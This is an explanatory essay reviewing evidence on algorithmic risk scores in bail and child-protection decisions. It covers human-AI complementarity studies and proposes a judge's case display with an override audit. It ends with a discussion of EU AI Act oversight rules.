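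Judges chose whom to release, so the fairest test of the PSA's effect on arrests compares everyone in the two randomly assigned halves of the trial. Imai and colleagues' figures imply that about 16% of people were arrested again within two years when judges hadn't seen the PSA and about 17% when they had. Chance could easily produce that gap. Judges used cash bail about five percentage points less often overall when they saw the PSA. If arrests didn't change, the people who avoided cash bail benefited with little harm to public safety, but the trial can't rule out a small increase in arrests.

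Utah's judges received the scores and the recommendation together, so this comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. The Kentucky results suggest the recommendation could account for much of the effect.

### Child-protection tools and injuries

The most encouraging result comes from child protection, where *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a risk tool for screening reports. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, interventions became more accurate, hospitals reported fewer injuries to children, and racial and economic gaps in intervention narrowed. Injuries are a much better test than agreement with the tool, because the agency exists partly to prevent them.

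*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies screening teams in a large county in the western United States. Because of a software limitation, the teams could see a 1-to-20 score at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. Comparing the two over about 130,000 records, the study found that access to the score made teams less likely to take up low-risk reports. Teams with the score also sent more of the reports they did take up to a less intrusive form of assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports didn't change.

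These effects were modest and weakened over time. Esthappan reports a similar pattern in Kentucky, citing work by Megan Stevenson that shows judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support for it waned. A trial that covers only the first few months could therefore overstate a tool's lasting effect.

Vaithianathan's research centre helped develop the Douglas County tool, so it had an interest in stronger findings than these modest ones. Other evidence is mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan describe Eiermann's 2024 study of 121 counties, which found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Those counties used tools after opening an investigation, when a score may have less effect.

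The injury result may differ from the bail trials because screening decisions can protect children. A caseworker who visits a family can arrange treatment for a parent or remove a child from danger, while a commissioner who sets $500 bail mostly affects whether the person can pay.

### Replacing the judge with the tool

If judges make poor use of a score, a court might consider letting the tool decide. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested this idea on interim data from the Dane County trial, so their results aren't independent of Danser and colleagues'. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, seeing the PSA raised the share of decisions that agreed with it from about 70% to 76%. It did not significantly change how often the judge made either mistake, a release that ended badly or a needless bail order.

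The trial had no group in which the tool, the PSA, decided alone, but the cases where it disagreed with the judge put a limit on how well it could have done. In 195 cases, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge, who hadn't seen the recommendation, gave a signature bond. About 5% of all cases led to an arrest for a violent crime. If 20 of these 195 did, which is about twice that rate, the judge was wrong about those 20 and the PSA would have been wrong about the other 175. In another 89 cases, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what would have happened without bail. Even if the PSA was right about all 89, the judge would have made 109 mistakes across the two sets of cases and the PSA 175.

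The actual estimates use the same logic, adjusted for case details. For violent arrests, following the PSA alone would have led to clearly more mistakes than the judge made. For all three outcomes, it would have led to more needless bail.

This counts a needless bail order and a missed violent arrest as equally bad, which few people would accept. When Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weights, their data favoured the judge as long as a missed violent arrest was no more than about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. Above that ratio, the data favoured neither the judge nor the PSA. Many people would put the ratio much higher, so the evidence against the PSA is weaker than the headline comparison suggests, though none of the tested ratios favoured the PSA.

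They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It too imposed more needless bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now an old model, and the prompt left it to decide which risks were "too high", so this test is weak evidence of what a current model could do with an explicit threshold.

### Why other studies favour the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of bail judges in another city did worse than their algorithm. Both findings could be right, because the two teams tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate fixed and tested whether the algorithm would have chosen better whom to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how many people they would subject to bail.

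A tool can pass the first test and fail the second. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 200 would be arrested again if released. As before, B is the harm from a missed arrest and C is the harm from a needless restriction.

| Who decides | People restricted | Needless restrictions | Missed arrests | Total mistakes | Total cost if B = 4C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 140 | 140 | 280 | 700C |
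| Tool, at the judge's rate | 200 | 130 | 130 | 260 | 650C |
| Tool's own recommendations | 400 | 280 | 80 | 360 | 600C |

When the tool restricts the same share of people as the judge, it makes 20 fewer mistakes. Its own recommendations make 80 more mistakes, because their cut-off restricts twice as many people. But if a missed arrest is four times as bad as a needless restriction, those harsher recommendations are the best of the three. Whether an algorithm appears to beat judges therefore depends on who chose the cut-off and how the researchers weighed the mistakes.

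The studies also measured different outcomes. Angelova and colleagues counted any missed court date or new arrest. The clearest result against the PSA concerns violent arrests, which are so rare that releasing everyone would produce few mistakes if all mistakes counted equally. The tools and courtrooms differed as well. In Dane County, the PSA only weakly separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. Commissioners there heard from lawyers on both sides, while the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mostly had only a written report.

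Each method has a weakness. Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate from the results of lenient judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this by relying on random assignment, but for the tool alone they get a range instead of a single estimate. Danser and colleagues instead measure the effect of showing a tool to people who remain free to ignore it. A tool could rank people better than judges do and still have no effect in such a trial if judges ignore it when it is right or if the intervention doesn't work.

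### Combining people and models

Experiments outside courts and welfare offices also give little reason to assume that a person with a model will do better than either would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about facts, long documents and deception.

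The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the majority answer among the people was right for 49.9%. Xu and colleagues then calibrated the confidence of the model and the people, and compared the two to choose between their answers to each question. This raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing correctly every time could have raised accuracy to about 78%.

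The obstacle was the model's poor resolution, which calibration doesn't improve. Its confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, so it did little to show which questions to pass to a person. A court that plans to send a judge only the cases a tool is uncertain about would have the same problem if the tool were no more uncertain when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people adopting answers the model already had right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

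GPT-5-mini is much weaker than today's leading models, so people may now have even fewer mistakes to catch on questions like these. The participants also had no private information about the questions, unlike the call screeners who resisted many of Allegheny County's faulty scores.

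## A case display built from these parts, and how to audit it

Allegheny County's call screeners could resist faulty scores partly because they could look up the facts behind them. A screen for the judge in the invented county can also let the judge look up those facts, and it can show other details that a bare "20%" leaves out. The table gives the text for the person with that score and the support for each element. "Experiment" means researchers have measured an effect on readers, "argument" means the element follows from the meaning of a probability, and "plausibility" means the element should help but has little direct evidence.

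| Element | What the judge reads | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and period | "New arrest for any offence before trial, usually within six months" | Argument |
| Action assumed | "If released without conditions" | Argument |
| Frequency and reference class | "20%. Of 1,000 people with this score whom judges released without conditions, 200 had a new arrest and 800 did not." | Experiment |
| Missing outcomes | "Judges detained another 250 people with this score. Nobody knows how many of them would have had a new arrest." | Argument |
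| Doubt about the figure | "With 1,000 cases, the true rate is probably between 18% and 23%. This person's record is complete." | Experiment, with mixed results |
| Features used | "Age 24. One conviction (2023). One missed court date (March 2025). No other pending charge. The score already includes these facts. Report any that are wrong." | Argument |
| Facts not used | "Job, housing, recent moves, letters, the officer's account. With this score, 60 of 600 people with a job had a new arrest, and 140 of 400 without one." | Plausibility |
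| Effect of acting | "Nobody has measured how much supervision lowers this risk." | Argument |

The frequency line has the best support, although most of the experiments involved patients or the public and measured how large a risk seemed to them. The list of unused facts is there because the Douglas County caseworkers guessed wrongly about what their tool included, but that study didn't test whether a list would have corrected them.

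The screen may be too long. Many bail hearings last less than five minutes, and a judge in a hurry may read only the largest number. The first three lines therefore belong at the top in large type, with the rest below.

### Recording a view before the score appears

The county can show the score as soon as the judge opens the file, or only after the judge has recorded an initial opinion. Designers call the second approach cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they see advice. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an online experiment that compared the two. About 1,150 people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and about 730 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. The table shows the results converted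 to Brier scores, where lower is better.

| What people saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| Score at once | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Score after a first estimate: the first estimate | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Score after a first estimate: the final estimate | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Score at once, then the real outcome of each case | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| The tool alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

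People who had to give their own estimate before seeing the score did best in both tasks, though by a small margin. Their first estimates were almost as good as those of people who could already see the score. Green and Chen's explanation is that seeing the tool's scores for earlier cases trained people to make better guesses about later ones.

Recording a first estimate also reduced racial differences. When people saw the score immediately, their estimates relative to the tool's were on average 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. When they recorded their own estimate first, the gap was 0.6 points.

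The main risk is that people will defend a view once they have stated it. The Douglas County teams opened the score after their discussion, and it changed only two decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in visual puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Keeping one's answer is sensible if confident people are usually right, but Green and Chen found that people's confidence in their estimates did not indicate how accurate they were.

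The first form should include "I need more information" as an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people were much less willing to withhold judgment when AI advice was available, and raising the stakes made no detectable difference. In one study, the advice reduced the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points without stakes and by 11 with them. A judge who sees "20%" first may feel able to decide without the missing court record.

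On balance, the county should ask decision-makers for an initial judgment before showing them the prediction, using a short scale such as low concern, high concern or need more information. The evidence comes from laypeople and the gain is modest, but the procedure takes a few seconds and produces data needed for an audit. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes how researchers already use the same sequence of judgment, advice and final decision to measure reliance.

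### Whether to add a recommendation

The screen has no recommendation. The Kentucky law suggests that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about risk, so whoever wrote one would have power over the outcome. For this person, a recommendation would also hide how much depends on the ratio of harms, since a ratio of three favours release and five favours restriction.

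There is also a reasonable case for using a common ratio. Without one, two judges can treat identical people differently because one is stricter, and nobody has voted on either judge's threshold. A county whose elected officials have openly chosen a ratio could show this line after the judge records a first view: "County policy treats a missed arrest as three times as bad as a needless restriction. At 20%, this favours release." The judge can then disagree with the risk, the ratio or both, and the record will show which.

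### Advice designed for the cases people get wrong

A county could also show advice only in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people, who each decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Players saw the job an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used only a personality type from A to E. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. All engineering applicants were good, so players needed no help with them, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good.

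| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for each type | 76.2% |
| The same, but withheld for types B and C | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| The same, but withheld for types B and C | 80.1% |

The best advice differed from the plain prediction only for type E. Most type E applicants were good, but mainly because of the engineers among them. The designed advice was to reject type E, and players could ignore it when they saw that the applicant was an engineer.

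The mathematics explains why a more accurate recommendation can be less useful. Let τ be the benefit of restricting a person instead of releasing them. Let A be 1 if the judge would restrict without advice, and F be 1 if the judge follows the advice given, with both 0 otherwise. If advice never pushes a judge in the opposite direction, and its existence doesn't change what the judge would do unaided, then

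gain from advice = E[τ(1 − A)F, where the advice is to restrict] − E[τAF, where the advice is to release]

Each term is an average over all cases, with zero for the cases it doesn't cover. The first term covers people the judge would have released but restricts because of the advice, and the second covers people the judge would have restricted but releases because of it. A correct recommendation that matches what the judge would have done without it adds nothing to either term.

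Withholding advice worked better than showing the plain prediction, but advice shown in every case worked best. That advice would be hard to build for a court. McLaughlin and Spiess knew every applicant's true quality, whereas a county can't see what detained people would have done, so it can't list the cases that judges get wrong. A recommendation to reject all type E applicants also misleads a reader who takes it as a summary of type E.

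Selective display may also change how people respond to the scores they see. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen in which people relied on advice more when it appeared only some of the time. Raji and Liu model the opposite effect, with judges following a score more when they see it in a larger share of cases. In their other models, judges respond less after many high-risk scores or after seeing the tool make mistakes, as clinicians do when a sepsis alarm goes off too often. These models are assumptions that Raji and Liu explored in simulations, so a county would have to test them by giving different judges the score in different shares of cases.

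If the county displayed only scores above 30%, a judge could infer from a blank screen that the score was 30% or lower. It is simpler to show a calibrated number every time and adapt it to what the judge knows, as the line about jobs does.

### Explanations beside the score

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI answer from the effect of its explanation. In their first study, 27 people chose an answer to a visual puzzle, then saw an AI model's answer, then saw an explanation of it. They could revise their choice at each stage.

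| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. A second study, with 100 people and harder puzzles, also found no detectable further gain from adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the answer.

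Explanations did help with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Among 80 people, those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI's own 60%. When the AI was wrong, people with the explanation still answered correctly only 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without it.

The difference probably arises because readers can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them more easily than they can check a description of how a model read a pattern. Cohen and colleagues changed the models as well as the task, so their studies can't confirm this.

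Most explanations of risk scores are closer to the puzzle case. Green and Chen tested a list of the features that had raised or lowered each score, partly to stop people counting those features twice. The list did not improve accuracy. Learning that a missed court date raised the score doesn't help a judge decide whether 20% is right, unless the person was in hospital that day or the missed date was somebody else's. The county's screen therefore shows the entries themselves, with dates and a request for corrections.

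### What to log and what to check

For each case, the county should store the screen as the judge saw it, the judge's first view and final decision, the main reason for any override, and later outcomes. The override form should offer a few fixed categories of reasons so that a clerk can count them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions errors in the data and unusual facts as grounds for overriding an algorithm, and adds that accuracy may not be a court's only goal. The form should therefore let judges record that a restriction would do unusual harm. It should also include a category for general impressions, so that judges who relied on one can report it honestly.

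The county should first check calibration among everyone released without conditions, then within groups defined by traits such as age, sex and race, and then among people for whom the judge overrode the recommendation. It should also compare how often judges override in each group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice.

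The next check is whether the overrides helped. An audit should add up the harms over many cases and compare the total with what the best use of the same information would have achieved. The rate of agreement with the tool doesn't show whether overrides helped, since a judge who always agrees adds nothing. Counting correct decisions is not much better, because it treats every mistake as equally bad and counts sound decisions as mistakes when they turn out wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who sees a skin condition that is most often melanoma and acts accordingly, which is sound given what the doctor knows, although this patient turns out to have psoriasis.

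### An audit of 200 overrides

Suppose the county adopts the policy line, under which a missed arrest counts as three times as bad as a needless restriction. Judges override it 200 times in a year. In 120 of these cases, the policy favoured restriction and the judge released the person. The people released in these cases had an average score of 35%, and the average was the same for each reason the judges gave. C is the harm of one needless restriction.

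| Judge's main reason | People | Arrests predicted | Arrests observed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the record | 20 | 7 | 2 | 12C |
| Fact outside the record, such as a job | 50 | 17.5 | 6 | 26C |
| Unusual harm from restriction | 20 | 7 | 7 | −8C |
| General impression | 30 | 10.5 | 9 | −6C |
| All | 120 | 42 | 24 | 24C |

In the first row, restricting all 20 people would have meant 18 needless restrictions, or 18C of harm. Releasing them led to two arrests, or 6C of harm, so the overrides avoided 12C. At the policy's ratio, the best rule based on these reasons would have accepted only the first two kinds of override and avoided 38C. The judges avoided 24C, or 63% of that.

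The third row shows how such a grade depends on values. These judges did not dispute the 35% risk. They thought a restriction would do twice the usual harm, perhaps by separating a parent from a newborn baby. The policy's ratio of three follows if an arrest does 4C of harm and a restriction does C, whoever is restricted. If the restriction instead does 2C, the net benefit of preventing an arrest falls to 2C and the threshold rises to 50%. Releasing these 20 people then caused a loss of 14C and restricting them would have caused a loss of 26C, so the overrides avoided a loss of 12C. The judges' total becomes 44C out of a possible 50C, or 88%, although no arrest figure has changed.

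The audit's results also depend on chance. With 24 arrests among 120 people, the true rate is probably between 14% and 28%, which includes the policy's threshold of 25%. The judges very likely chose people whose risk was lower than their scores indicated, but the audit can't establish that releasing them was better at the policy's ratio. For general impressions, the range is 17% to 48%, which is too wide to show that relying on them did harm. Choosing the best reasons in hindsight also makes the benchmark look better than it is, so the county should test the resulting rule on the next year's cases.

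Now suppose the policy favoured restriction for 300 white defendants and 500 Black defendants, and the 120 people who received the lenient override included 60 from each group. Judges then made that override for 20% of the white defendants and 12% of the Black defendants. If 15 of the 60 white defendants and nine of the 60 Black defendants had a new arrest, judges may have demanded stronger reasons before releasing a Black defendant. Chance could produce a difference of six arrests, and the two groups may have had different scores, so the difference is a reason to read the files before drawing a conclusion.

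In the other 80 overrides, the policy favoured release and the judge detained the person. These 80 people had an average score of 15%, so if the scores were right for them, about 12 would have been arrested again if released. Detaining the group was worthwhile only if at least 20 would have been arrested again.

| Arrests if all 80 had been released | Harm avoided by detaining them |
|---|---|
| 0 | −80C |
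| 12 | −32C |
| 20 | 0 |
| 80 | 240C |

Because nobody observed these outcomes, the effect of all 200 overrides could be anything from 56C of added harm to 264C of harm avoided. The audit therefore can't show whether the judges' overrides were good or bad overall.

Missing outcomes also weaken the result for the 120 people released. The policy led judges to restrict most other people with high scores, so the county can't tell whether 35% was too high for everyone with a high score. If it was, the county should relabel the scores instead of crediting the judges. The near match between predicted and observed arrests for general impressions is a hint that the scores were about right, but it rests on only 30 people.

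The county can still randomly vary which judges see the screen, much as Dane County varied which cases came with the PSA, and learn whether the screen changes the number of mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a related method, in which the designer randomises recommendations and learns from the results which ones to give.

Judges should get the findings as a yearly table of reasons and rates, because seeing outcomes case by case can push people toward extreme predictions. In Green and Chen's experiment, the tool's benefit for defendants almost disappeared when people learned the outcome after each case. After the first outcome, many began predicting 0% or 100%, apparently because each result was either an arrest or no arrest.

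### What the law asks of such a display

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed official rules for such tools. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, credit and public benefits. In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and how to interpret its output. *Article 14* requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and disregard or override that output.

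The county's screen is consistent with these duties, but they don't require most of it. A provider could report accuracy with a ranking measure such as AUC, which doesn't assess calibration. Neither article expressly requires the reference class, the action assumed in estimating a probability, or the number of missing outcomes. Article 13 also concerns instructions for the organisation using the system, and a judge may never read them.

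According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*, the organisation itself must provide competent oversight, keep logs for at least six months and inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions. Six months is too short for an audit like the county's, because some cases won't have reached trial by then.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. As of its October 2026 update, the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), lists only one finished standard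 for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The closest equivalent in the United States is HTI-1, a federal rule issued in December 2023. It required developers of certified health record software to let users see details of predictive tools, including their intended use, training data and validation. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing that requirement.

Laws that rely on human oversight assume that people can tell when a tool is wrong. Green and Chen found no display that let people judge the tool's accuracy or their own, and they criticise the *Loomis* ruling for relying on judges' discretion in this way. Ben Green has since argued that oversight rules can legitimise poor tools, because an agency can adopt a faulty system, point to the person overseeing it as the safeguard, and blame that person when something goes wrong. In an interview with Hendrix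 (2026), *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green adds that a tool can pass tests of accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want what it provides. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, also complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea".

This is a strong argument against a rule that requires only that a person be able to override. It doesn't show that oversight is useless, since Allegheny County's call screeners did resist many wrong scores. An agency that relies on reviewers as a safeguard should have to show that the safeguard works. In a training session, the county could give its judges 50 old files, ten with wrong entries, and publish how many of the ten they caught and how many sound scores they rejected.
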